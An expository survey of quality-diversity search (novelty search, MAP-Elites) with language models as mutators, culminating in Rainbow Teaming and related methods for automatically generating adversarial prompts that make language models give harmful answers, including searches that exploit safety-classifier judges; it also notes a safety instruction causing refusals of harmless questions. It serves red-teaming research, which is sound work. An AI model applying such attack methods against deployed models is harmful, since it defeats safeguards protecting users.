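# Quality-diversity search with language models as mutation operators for adversarial scenarios

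## Searching for many kinds of failure at once

Quality-diversity search algorithms return a collection of good solutions, each of a different kind, where an ordinary search algorithm returns only the best one it can find. They come from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows its methods from natural selection. Roboticists have used them to build repertoires of walking styles for six-legged robots. They can also test an AI system, in which case a "solution" is an input that makes the system fail. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used them to test language models and agents that play a football video game.

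A scenario is whatever the search varies, which may be a prompt, a task for an agent, or the starting conditions of a simulation. The target is the model, agent or population of agents under test. Quality, which most papers call fitness, measures how badly the target fails in a scenario.

### Why the single worst failure is not enough

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which applied quality-diversity search to adversarial prompts, gives two practical reasons to look for many kinds of failure. First, a diagnosis that covers only some kinds of weakness misses the rest. Second, developers who retrain a model on its failures need varied examples to make it resist varied attacks.

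Finding one extreme failure is still useful. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a method that searches a simulation for the most likely failure of an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car. If the search succeeds, the tester knows that no other single failure is more likely. But the car could have a thousand other failures, each only slightly less likely, and together they could make it much more dangerous than that one failure would alone.

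Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing, a search of this sort, tends to rediscover the same types of failure and often finds crashes that no driver could have avoided.

Language models trained to attack other language models behave much the same way. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning while also retraining the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward was 1 if a classifier model judged the attack successful, and 0 otherwise. Tava measured variety as the average distance between attacks written for the same harmful request, using numerical representations that put similar texts close together. After 24 updates in each of three runs, this distance had fallen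 to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of its starting value, though in two of the runs it first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times that value. Over the same 24 updates, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

The way the reward is calculated explains much of this. For each request the attacker writes 16 attacks, and training makes the ones that beat the group average more probable. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, whether the four successes use four unrelated tricks or one trick in four wordings. In Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks that most resembled a winner from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a loser. The follow-up also kept the target fixed to test whether the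 target's growing resistance caused the narrowing. The attacker's spread still fell to 0.496 of its initial value by the twelfth update, compared with 0.891 when the target kept learning. The size of that gap is uncertain because each condition had only one run, but narrowing clearly doesn't require a target that keeps learning.

The objective alone gives reason to expect mode collapse, the narrowing of a generator's output to a few recurring forms. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) writes the standard aim as maximising the expected reward of the attacker's prompts. An average can never exceed its largest term, so an attacker that always writes the highest-scoring prompt is already optimal.

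The obvious fix is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success, but results have been mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a diversity reward sometimes improved both, but also made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor attackers. *PIPETTE* (2026), which deals with malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads, found that attackers could satisfy a diversity bonus by rewording a few strategies. In the examples in *Active Attacks* (2025), earlier methods, including one with a novelty bonus, converged on a single category of harm, while the paper's own method reached 6 of 11 categories.

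When a diversity bonus measures how much texts differ, a search can raise it by rewording the same failure, but the tester wants different kinds of failure. In quality-diversity search, the tester defines those kinds in advance. The idea comes from work on robots in mazes.

### From fitness to novelty

An evolutionary algorithm improves solutions by trial and error. It starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, and scores each with a fitness function. Selection picks the candidates that will have offspring, usually favouring high scorers. Mutation produces the offspring by copying a parent and changing something in the copy. Some algorithms also combine two parents, which is called crossover. The cycle then repeats. Nobody needs to know why a candidate scored well, so the method works on systems that a tester can run but not inspect.

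Selecting on score alone tends to make a population uniform, because descendants of the current best crowd out everything else. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives an example from earlier work by Clune and others on evolving soft robots. The robots had an impressive variety of body shapes across separate runs, but within any one run most of them looked alike.

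Crowding can keep a search from reaching its goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, with fitness defined as closeness to the exit when time ran out. The maze had dead ends near the exit. A robot stuck in one of them scored well, and every route to the exit led first through places that scored worse. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive because pursuing higher scores leads the search away from the solution. Fitness-based evolution solved their hard maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting parents at random solved it in 4.

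Their alternative, novelty search, throws the goal away. It scores each controller by how unusual its behaviour is, where "behaviour" in the maze means the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ in behaviour:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbours come from the current population and from a permanent archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already found. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs.

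It works because of what Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones. A robot that ends up in a far corner scores poorly on distance to the exit, but its descendants may get around the wall. In a search over kinds of failure, a stepping stone is a scenario of one kind whose descendants succeed as another kind.

A less famous result from the same paper matters more for testing. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so robots could wander into empty space and keep reaching new positions indefinitely. Novelty search succeeded in 5 runs out of 100 and fitness-based search in 2, which is not a significant difference. Testing a language model is probably similar to searching this open maze, because there are endless new prompts that have no effect on the target.

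The search therefore has to reward quality again, but without letting one global winner take over. In another paper of the same year, Lehman and Stanley proposed *novelty search with local competition*, in which each candidate competes on performance only against the 15 candidates most similar to it in behaviour. Mouret and Clune retell the argument for this: if speed is the only criterion, butterflies and bacteria have to compete with bears and badgers, and nobody learns what the fastest butterfly looks like. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) treats the method as perhaps the first true quality-diversity algorithm, using a name that Pugh and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The method's weakness is that neighbourhoods shift as the population moves, and Mouret and Clune found it hard to predict which regions such a search would favour at any given moment. They replaced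 the neighbourhoods with a fixed grid.

### MAP-Elites

The result was MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. *DEI* (2026) still calls it the canonical quality-diversity algorithm.

The formal problem needs two functions. Let X be the set of all possible scenarios. The quality function f assigns each scenario x a number f(x). The descriptor function d assigns it a behavioural descriptor d(x), the list of features that places the scenario in one kind or another. A feature may concern the scenario itself or what the target does in it. An ordinary search looks for the one x that maximises f(x) over all of X. Quality-diversity search sets a separate problem for every descriptor value z:

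find the x with d(x) = z that maximises f(x).

To make the number of problems finite, the tester divides each feature into a few values or intervals. Each combination is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive. Each cell holds at most one scenario, its elite, the highest-quality one found so far with that descriptor. Grids grow quickly, with three features of ten values each already making 1,000 cells.

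It would be convenient to go straight to a cell and solve it. But many scenarios share a descriptor, and in general nobody knows where a scenario will land before trying it out. MAP-Elites gets around this by generating candidates and sorting them afterwards:

1. Generate some random scenarios, run the target on each, record quality and descriptor, and put each scenario in its cell. If several land in the same cell, keep the best.
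2. Pick a filled cell at random, every filled cell having the same chance, and copy its elite.
3. Mutate the copy. For a robot controller this can mean adding random noise to some numbers; for a scenario written in words it means rewriting.
4. Run the target on the mutant and record its quality and descriptor.
5. Look up the cell that the descriptor indicates. If the cell is empty, or if its elite has lower quality than the mutant, store the mutant there and discard the old elite. Otherwise discard the mutant.
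6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The search compares scenarios by quality only at step 5, and only with others of the same kind. A catastrophic failure therefore can't replace a mild one in another cell, and both have an equal chance of becoming a parent. A mutant can land in a different cell from its parent, so one kind of failure can lead to another.

Two numbers summarise an archive. Coverage is the number of filled cells divided by the total number of cells, and the QD-score is the sum of the elites' quality over all filled cells. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) defines both this way. Mouret and Clune instead divide by the number of cells that can be filled, because some combinations of features may not exist. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022)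 reports coverage as a count of filled cells and rescales quality to run from 0 to 1 before summing. Figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable. The QD-score also combines the number of elites with their quality, so three elites at 0.30 and nine at 0.10 both give 0.90.

### A worked example

In an invented example, forty purchasing agents, each an AI system that places orders for a company, trade in a simulated marketplace. The target is the whole population of agents. Each scenario introduces one disturbance at the start, and its quality is the share of orders that fail. The archive has three rows for the cause of the disturbance (false message, service outage, hostile agent) and three columns for the number of agents first affected (1, 2 to 5, 6 or more), which makes nine cells.

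The search begins with a single seed, a false message to one agent about a supplier's stock. One order in ten fails, so the seed goes into the cell (false message, 1) with quality 0.10.

A mutation turns the message into an outage in which one agent loses its connection to the supplier. A quarter of the orders now fail, and the loop stores the mutant in the cell (service outage, 1) because that cell is empty. Next the loop picks the seed again and produces another false message about stock. This one scores 0.08, less than the seed in the same cell, so the loop discards it. Then the loop picks the outage as the parent and mutates it into a false report to one agent that the supplier is offline. This scores 0.30 and replaces the seed.

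| Scenario | Cell | Quality | What happens | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | false message, 1 | 0.10 | fills an empty cell | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| Outage | service outage, 1 | 0.25 | fills an empty cell | 2/9 | 0.35 |
| Second stock message | false message, 1 | 0.08 | rejected | 2/9 | 0.35 |
| False outage report | false message, 1 | 0.30 | replaces the seed | 2/9 | 0.55 |

The outage was a stepping stone here because the best false message, a different kind of scenario, descends from it. With the same four trials, a search for the single worst scenario would have returned only the false outage report, and the developer would not have learned that a real outage does nearly as much damage. However, coverage does not measure damage. A hostile agent that caused no failed orders would fill an empty cell and raise coverage to 3/9, while the QD-score would stay at 0.55.

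### How well the loop works

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling on a small problem, evolving neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel artificial retina. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites achieved higher coverage than the other three, and random sampling filled more cells than the conventional algorithm. Surprisingly, MAP-Elites also found the best single network, even though the conventional algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception, in which selecting only for performance can trap a search in a local optimum. They describe these data as preliminary.

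They also traced the elites' ancestry. Most elites had parents in nearby cells, but the full lineages of four randomly chosen elites often passed through many regions of the grid. This is fairly direct evidence for stepping stones, though it comes from only four lineages.

MAP-Elites can fill every cell of its archive and still score poorly. Pugh and colleagues ran it 20 times on a small maze with an archive of 1,024 cells. Most runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000 out of a possible 1,024,000, but three scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Every cell was full in those three runs, but many held robots that had never left the main dead end. Pugh and colleagues suspect that keeping only one elite per cell can cause this stagnation, because it discards weaker candidates that might have led to better ones. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) make the same criticism of archives of adversarial prompts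 in *RainbowPlus*.

As a simple remedy, Pugh and colleagues added a second slot to each cell, where a candidate that loses to the elite still has a 30% chance of being kept. When the descriptor was the robot's final position, this version made significantly more progress than plain MAP-Elites on both of their harder mazes.

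## Language models as mutation operators

Step 3 of the MAP-Elites loop, mutating an elite, is easy when the elite is a list of numbers. Adding a little random noise to a robot controller, for example, usually produces another that still works and behaves slightly differently. But a random change to one symbol of a program will probably stop it from running, and a random change to one word of a prompt will often leave either gibberish or a prompt with the same effect as before. Researchers in genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs, have long worked around this by choosing a small set of commands for each task, so that random changes have a reasonable chance of doing something useful.

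The mutator is the language model that serves as the search's mutation operator, the procedure behind step 3. It can rename a variable everywhere in a program at once, or change the end of a story and adjust the beginning to match. What it writes usually makes sense, and its changes tend to resemble the ones people make, so it makes some changes far more often than others. This matters when a search calls it thousands of times.

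### Evolution through Large Models

*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022), co-written by both inventors of novelty search, started this line of research. Its mutation operator was a model with 300 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained on code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers store their code and record every revision. Each training example contained the file before the change, the programmer's short description of the change (the "commit message"), and the change itself. The model learned to predict the change from the file and the message. After training, it could write a plausible edit for any program and any message.

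The commit message therefore works as an instruction. In the main experiment, the search drew one of three messages at random for each mutation: "Changed make_walker function" (40% of the time), "Changed parameters in make_walker function" (30%) and "Small change to make_walker function" (30%). None of them includes a goal. The mutator only supplies sensible variations, and the archive determines which ones remain.

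To compare a language model with random mutation, Lehman and colleagues deliberately broke a short function that checks whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They added up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and one wrong number) and counted how often a single mutation repaired everything. If random mutation fixes one bug with probability p, it fixes n independent bugs with probability roughly pⁿ, and its success rate did fall exponentially. With all five bugs, it never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The language model's success rate fell noticeably only when the fifth bug, the wrong number, was added, and it still managed some complete repairs. The four misnamed variables are the same mistake made four times, and a model trained on human edits can correct them together.

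The model had help from the commit message "Fixed bugs" and a description of what the function should do, which random mutation can't use. So the test shows that the model can make coordinated edits towards a known goal, which is not quite what a mutator does in an open search.

The main experiment used Sodarace, a two-dimensional simulation of walking robots built from point masses and oscillating springs. The search evolved Python programs that list a robot's masses and springs. The mutator had not been trained on any Sodarace programs. Quality was the distance the robot covered on flat ground in a fixed time. The descriptor was the robot's height, width and mass, each divided into 12 intervals, for a total of 1,728 cells.

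Each run began with one of four mediocre robot programs written by hand: a square, a wheel-like shape with spokes, and two that lay masses out on a grid and connect them by a formula. Lehman and colleagues ran the search three times from each seed, with 2,000 rounds of 512 mutations, or 1,024,000 evaluations per run. Most runs filled nearly the whole archive, but runs from the square filled it more slowly. A heavy robot needs many joined squares, so mutations first had to add a loop or a chain of function calls to the program, which took a long time in some runs.

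Lehman and colleagues then trained the mutator further on the mutations that the archive had accepted. After this training, more of its edits produced programs that ran, and the number of filled cells and the QD-score rose. In preliminary tests, further rounds brought diminishing returns.

In the next stage, Lehman and colleagues trained other language models to write robot programs directly. The training data were 280,000 programs from nine runs with the improved mutator, all for robots that reached at least half of the best known distance for their cell. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train these models to suit the robot to the terrain, such as a low tunnel or bumpy ground. This mostly worked, although training sometimes broke down. In early attempts, the models drifted towards producing a single robot that could handle some of the terrains, much as Tava's attackers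 drifted towards a few attacks. Lehman and colleagues prevented this by choosing sets of terrains that no single robot could handle.

They also had to discard runs from the wheel-like seed, despite their high QD-scores. Many of the robots in these runs moved chaotically, in ways that seemed to depend on the exact starting conditions on flat ground, and preliminary experiments suggested that including them harmed the later stages. An archive of failures could have the same problem if its elites work only under the exact conditions of the test.

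The robot experiment is good evidence that a language model can drive MAP-Elites from one poor example to thousands of varied solutions in a domain absent from its training data. It doesn't show how much of that was due to the language model, because the comparison with random mutation covered only the broken function and a similar repair task. Familiar syntax also helped, as the mutator did better once the commands for building a robot looked like ordinary Python. A mutator does not need special training on code changes, since general-purpose models with a suitable prompt did at least as well as the specially trained one on the repair tasks.

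### Recombination by example

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) introduces an even simpler operator that needs no instruction. A language model predicts how a text continues, so if the text is a list of similar items, the likely continuation is another item of the same sort. The search picks a few parents, writes them one below the other, lets the model continue the list, and uses the new lines as offspring. With several parents this is a form of crossover, and with one parent it is mutation.

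Meyerson and colleagues first tested their language-model operator on binary strings of length six. The model needed only three parents to produce valid new strings reliably. Four parents gave the most new strings; with five, the model more often copied one of them. The offspring also resembled their parents, which evolution requires. When the parents were close to the all-ones string, the offspring were significantly closer to all ones than to all zeros. In a search for the string of ten ones, the operator succeeded in 16 of 20 runs, while conventional crossover with occasional random flips succeeded in all 20.

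They then used the operator in MAP-Elites. In one experiment, the search tried to make a gloomy quotation sound positive. A sentiment classifier scored quality, and the descriptor was the distance in meaning from the original. For all three quotations tested, the archive ended with a higher QD-score than the same number of sentences generated from the original quotations alone. But the cells furthest from the original often held repetitive, unrelated text, such as one compliment repeated three times. The quality score didn't penalise this because the classifier measured only positivity.

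In another experiment, Meyerson and colleagues evolved the walking robots again, putting one to three parent programs in the prompt. Using more parents or a larger model generally filled more cells and raised the QD-score. Even with the largest model, which had six billion parameters, only about 30% of the offspring were valid robots.

Meyerson and colleagues explain the operator by comparing it to an older family of algorithms that fit a probability distribution to the good solutions and then sample new ones from it. An ideal version of the language model would infer from parents x₁ … xₖ the distribution

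D* = argmax over D of p(D) · Πᵢ p(xᵢ | D)

and draw the offspring from D*. The product measures how well a distribution explains the parents. The factor p(D) is the prior, which measures how common such a distribution is in the kind of data the model was trained on. In a test with six-bit strings, the model's output did move closer to that of a classical algorithm of this family as the number of parents grew. With only two or three parents, however, the product has few terms and the prior counts for a lot. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect the offspring to drift towards whatever was common in training.

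Meyerson and colleagues found further support for this when they evolved prompts for an image generator to make the picture as red, green or blue as possible. When a language model wrote prompts from scratch, without parent prompts, the results soon stopped improving. Prompts picked at random from a human-written collection eventually did better than these, which Meyerson and colleagues attributed to the greater diversity of the human prompts. Crossover with the language model did best, but only when the model's prompt began with a line stating the goal. Without that line, it did about as well as splicing together pieces of two prompts.

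### Models that mutate and judge

The archives described so far depend on a simulator or a ready-made classifier to measure quality and kind. That works for the weight of a robot, but not for the genre of a story or most of what a tester wants to know about an adversarial prompt. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), one language model writes a new text from a few parents, as in language model crossover, and another judges the text's quality and kind.

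For quality, the judge answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good story about a spy and a politician. The score is based on the judge's probability of "yes" relative to "no". The descriptor comes from a similar question, such as whether the story is romance or horror. These probabilities did not track human impressions evenly. A small change in probability near either end of the scale could go with a large change in the text, so Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower there.

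The method's archive had a significantly higher QD-score than four alternatives on opinion pieces and short stories, in five runs of 2,000 iterations each. Two of the alternatives reused a fixed set of examples, one drew on everything generated so far, and the last kept only the 100 highest-quality texts. Selecting for quality alone was no better overall than reusing the fixed examples, and it was often worse on story genre.

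Human readers saw much less difference. Bradley and colleagues had people rate a selection of the texts without knowing where each came from, and computed a QD-score from the ratings. The archive scored 0.772 and the simplest alternative, a fixed prompt, scored 0.767. The readers also rated the fixed prompt's texts higher for quality, at 4.13 on average against 3.90. Some of the archive's advantage may therefore exist only in the judge's scores. Those scores stopped matching human opinion at the very top of the range, between 0.995 and 1, so Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search exploited the judge. A search for failures runs the same risk if it uses a language model to identify them.

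The last experiment used GPT-4 to write and judge poems. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones, and the judge rated quality from 1 to 10. The mutator received a parent poem and an instruction to write an excellent poem in another genre and tone. After 200 iterations, the archive's QD-score was 130. Repeatedly rewriting the same first poem gave 99, and asking for 200 poems without further guidance gave 76.

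Some cells still stayed empty, including those for limericks. The descriptor in this version was measured, meaning that the judge identified the genre and tone of each finished poem, and the mutator's instruction did not name a target cell. Limericks appeared when Bradley and colleagues picked a genre and tone at random and included them in the instruction. A descriptor assigned in advance is called a prescribed descriptor, and later archives of adversarial prompts rely on it heavily. Prescribing the cell may account for most of the improvement here, because asking GPT-4 for a new poem of a random genre and tone, with no parent, scored about as well. Starting from a parent gave a better score only with an older version of GPT-4.

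People still had to choose the descriptors, and their choice affected the stories in unexpected ways. When the descriptor was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero at the expense of the interaction between the two characters. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to propose descriptors.

### How far a mutation moves

A search needs small mutations to improve scenarios that already work and large ones to reach new kinds of scenario. With random noise, the experimenter sets the mutation size directly. The obvious approach with a language model is to ask for a given size in the prompt, but whether this works depends on the model and on how size is defined.

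Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, asked two OpenAI models to change a given percentage of a program, from 2% to 40%. GPT-3.5-turbo changed a large part of the code regardless of the percentage requested. GPT-4o came reasonably close to the requested percentage, especially when the prompt gave the number of lines it could change. However, the amount of changed text is a poor measure of how much the program's behavior changes. Reversing one comparison in a trading program can turn nearly every purchase into a sale, while a complete rewrite may leave every trade the same.

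Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, therefore measured the size of a mutation by what the program does. Their programs trade futures, and at every hour each program either gives or withholds four signals, for entering and leaving a long or a short position. To compare a parent πₐ with its child π_b, they run both on the same N hours of market data s₁ … s_N and compute the share of hours in which the signals differ:

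d(πₐ, π_b) = (1/N) · Σₜ 1[πₐ(sₜ) ≠ π_b(sₜ)]

If parent and child differ in 600 of 6,000 hours, the displacement is 0.1. Siper and colleagues classed displacement as low below 0.165, medium from 0.165 to 0.466, and high above 0.466.

One study trained an eight-billion-parameter model to mutate a program by a displacement specified by the search. It made training examples by damaging successful programs step by step with random edits and then reversing the order, so that each example led from a worse program to a better one at a known distance. Another model described the programs in plain English, and the mutator edited these descriptions and translated them back into code. In a second round of training, the mutator learned to prefer, between two children of the same parent, the one whose displacement fitted the requested one.

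Siper and colleagues tested the result in 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each, using three search algorithms, including MAP-Elites, and three markets. The table compares three versions of the mutator. Progress is the area under the curve of the best score so far, so a higher number means a faster search. The last column is the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, on market data not used in the search.

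| Training | Correlation of requested and actual size | Progress of the search | Mean result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words "low", "medium" or "high" | 0.018 | 437 | −0.06 |
| Examples with measured displacement | 0.310 | 528 | 0.48 |
| The same, then preferences between children | 0.824 | 751 | 0.45 |

The words for edit strength had almost no effect on behaviour by themselves, but after the full training they determined what kind of edit the model made. At low strength, 86% of edits changed only a number, compared with fewer than 1% at high strength, where the model mostly replaced market indicators, reversed comparisons or restructured the program. Control is still coarse, since medium requests covered a wide range and the effect levelled off at the high end. Better control made the search faster but did not improve the average result on new data.

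Editing descriptions also made drastic drops in a working child's score less common, at 9% of mutations compared with 14% for random edits to the code.

A tester would like the same control over scenarios, with the target's response in place of the trades, but this is likely to be harder to achieve. ELMER's training used more than 13,000 examples of mutations and another 14,735 pairs of children. Siper and colleagues could label them easily because a trading program does the same thing every time it runs on the same data. Responses from a language model take more resources to collect and vary from one attempt to the next. Some recent searches also guide the mutator with a record of what an agent did during a failed task.

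### What the mutator does without selection

All these searches combine mutation with selection, so it is hard to tell what the mutator would do on its own. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They gave a model a program and asked for a mutated version, which became the next parent regardless of its quality. If a mutant broke the rules of the language, the model had to try again. Each chain ended after 300 accepted mutations.

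The programs steer an agent around a grid and are written in a small language with conditions, loops, four tests (such as whether there is a wall ahead) and a few actions. Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct structures in each chain. To get a program's structure, they replaced every action, direction, test and logical operator with a placeholder, so two programs that differ only in turning left or right have the same structure.

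The experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and started each from three programs of different sizes, for a total of 150 chains. For comparison, another 150 chains used a classical operator that replaces a random part of the program with random code. The classical chains visited about 270 programs and 143 structures on average. Of the language model's chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 structures, with a median of about 10. In a chain of 300 steps, fewer than 20 structures means that over 93% of the mutations produced a structure the chain had already visited.

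The comparison somewhat favours random mutation. Replacing part of a program with random code changes its structure almost by design, while many of the 50 instructions asked for a small change. But 300 small changes could still lead far from the starting program, and these chains kept returning to earlier versions. In one chain, the program changed for a while and then alternated between the same two versions for most of the 300 steps. Such two-step cycles were common. The usual cycle in program structure was even shorter, because the mutation changed a detail and left the structure alone. Gurkan and colleagues note that language models also fall into two-step cycles when they paraphrase a text repeatedly, and paraphrasing is closer to what a search over prompts does.

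Counting different programs can hide a lack of structural variety. Five of the instructions asked for a "slightly" altered program or for "minor" or "small" changes. From the largest starting program, the five chains using these instructions each produced 155 to 241 different programs but only 4 to 7 structures.

Wording made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from the medium-sized program:

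| Instruction | Mean number of programs | Mean number of structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The first instruction practically matches random mutation. Gurkan and colleagues warn that the effect of a wording is hard to predict. For example, two instructions both asked for a change in structure, but from the smallest program one led to 7 structures and the other to 47. There is some pattern, though, since only 20 of the 150 chains reached 20 or more structures, and 15 of those came from five instructions that all asked for creative, exploratory or structural changes. A single chain is also only a rough guide, as the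 first instruction in the table had produced only 162 programs and 86 structures from the same starting program in the original experiment.

The choice of model also mattered. Gurkan and colleagues ran the same four instructions on seven models or settings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. One chain from Claude Sonnet 4 contained only 6 programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs, the maximum for a chain, and 225 structures, well above the figure for random mutation. The two models tested with and without reasoning both explored more with it, and the models ranked largely the same for all four instructions. But each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, and all the models except Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite date from 2025, so the ranking may not apply to newer models.

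The bias towards a few structures therefore depends on the model and the instruction, and a tester can reduce it a great deal by choosing both well. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running a few chains without selection to find out which combinations keep producing new structures.

There are two reasons not to apply the numbers directly to a search for failures. The language in the experiment was very small, and the model had probably seen little like it in training. More importantly, Gurkan and colleagues looked only at how the programs were written and never ran them. Two programs with the same structure can behave quite differently, as ELMER's trading programs did when a single comparison changed. In the robot archive, changing a number in the program can make a robot taller or wider and move it to another cell. A mutator that rarely invents a new structure can therefore still fill much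 of the grid, although the runs that began with a square were slow where the robot needed a new structure.

MAP-Elites also selects a random elite before each mutation, which may interrupt a cycle before it becomes established. Gurkan and colleagues leave open how far selection or an archive can counteract a mutator's tendencies.

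## Rainbow Teaming and later archives of adversarial prompts

Rainbow Teaming applies MAP-Elites to prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. Its archive has two features, the type of harm and the style of attack. Samvelyan and colleagues used ten types of harm, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten styles, such as role play and slang, so a full archive holds 100 prompts, one per cell. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was both the mutator and the judge, and most of the targets were much smaller models.

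### One iteration

The mutator first writes some prompts from scratch for the types of harm and rewrites them in the attack styles. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive at random, every elite having the same chance.
2. Pick a different cell as the destination, with better odds for cells whose elites are weak.
3. Have the mutator rewrite the parent for the destination's type of harm, and then rewrite the result in the destination's style.
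4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send the new prompt to the target.
6. Show the judge the target's response next to its response to the destination's current elite, and ask which is more harmful. If the new response wins, the new prompt replaces the elite.

For example, if the parent prompt is about fraud and uses role play, and the destination cell is cybercrime with slang, the mutator first changes the subject to cybercrime and then rewrites the prompt in slang.

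For step 2, the search needs a measure of weakness. It uses the probability, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, that the response to a cell's elite is unsafe. Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, a follow-up, give a formula for the odds. If F is this probability for a cell, the chance of picking the cell is proportional to

exp((1 − F) / T)

with T = 0.1. A cell at 0.2 is then e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely to be the destination as a cell at 0.9. (The formula in Samvelyan and colleagues' pseudocode would favour strong cells, but their text clearly describes a bias towards weak ones.) With odds this steep, a few cells in which the target never fails could take up most of the search.

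The filter in step 4 measures the overlap in word sequences and discards about 24% of new prompts. Without it, the archives became much more repetitive. In step 6 the judge votes several times, with the two responses shown in both orders, because language models tend to favour one position.

An iteration takes two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, and each call handles a batch of at least 16 prompts. A run of 2,000 iterations therefore tries at least 32,000 prompts to fill 100 cells.

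### Choosing the cell before writing the prompt

Standard MAP-Elites mutates a solution and then determines which cell the result belongs in. Rainbow Teaming instead chooses the cell before mutating, which is called using a prescribed descriptor, and the new prompt competes for that cell even if it doesn't fit the cell's description. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. The search doesn't need a classifier, which could put prompts in the wrong cells. The mutator can't neglect whole categories, as GPT-4 did with limericks in the poetry experiment. And the search can focus on cells that still lack a good attack.

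The disadvantage is that nothing in the loop checks whether the prompt fits its cell. The judge's instructions are only to pick the more harmful response, and they don't mention the cell. A prompt that elicits a response about weapons could therefore replace the existing prompt in the fraud cell.

This doesn't seem to have happened often for the type of harm. Samvelyan and colleagues had Llama Guard count an attack as successful only if the response was harmful in the way the attack's cell required, and 95% of the prompts in the archives for Llama 2 passed. They ran no similar check on attack style.

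### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare responses, although scoring each one would have taken less compute, because earlier research had found that language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one. A score also has a maximum, and once an elite reaches it, no later prompt can score higher. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a more recent MAP-Elites study of Google's Gemma models, has this limitation because it uses a scale with only five values between 0 and 1.

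To test their choice of a judge that compares responses, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced it with Llama Guard's probability that a response is unsafe. The resulting archives did better than the usual ones according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search exploited Llama Guard's errors. The archive also changed little once scores reached their maximum, while the version with comparisons kept replacing elites. This is weaker evidence for using comparisons, because a judge that sometimes picks the wrong response would also keep replacing elites.

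### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archives successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate was at least 90% against the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

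Putting a safety instruction before every prompt lowered the attack success rate against Llama 2 from 92% to 51%, but the model then also refused some harmless questions.

In a small test, the automated verdicts were about as reliable as human ones. Four of the researchers labelled 100 responses and agreed with one another 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time. In a separate cybersecurity test, human experts accepted fewer of the attacks than the automated judge did.

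The search could choose its own requests, so the 92% success rate does not mean that these models would answer almost any harmful request. A cell for fraud and role play, for example, only needs some request about fraud that the target will answer. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested 100 specific requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, with ten prompts per request and four attempts per prompt. Llama Guard classified 66 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, covering 41 of the requests. JailbreakBench's own classifier counted only 8 successful prompts, covering 7 requests.

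Even so, Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly refines an attack for one request. With the same mutator and twice as many prompts, PAIR had 14 successes according to Llama Guard and one according to the other classifier.

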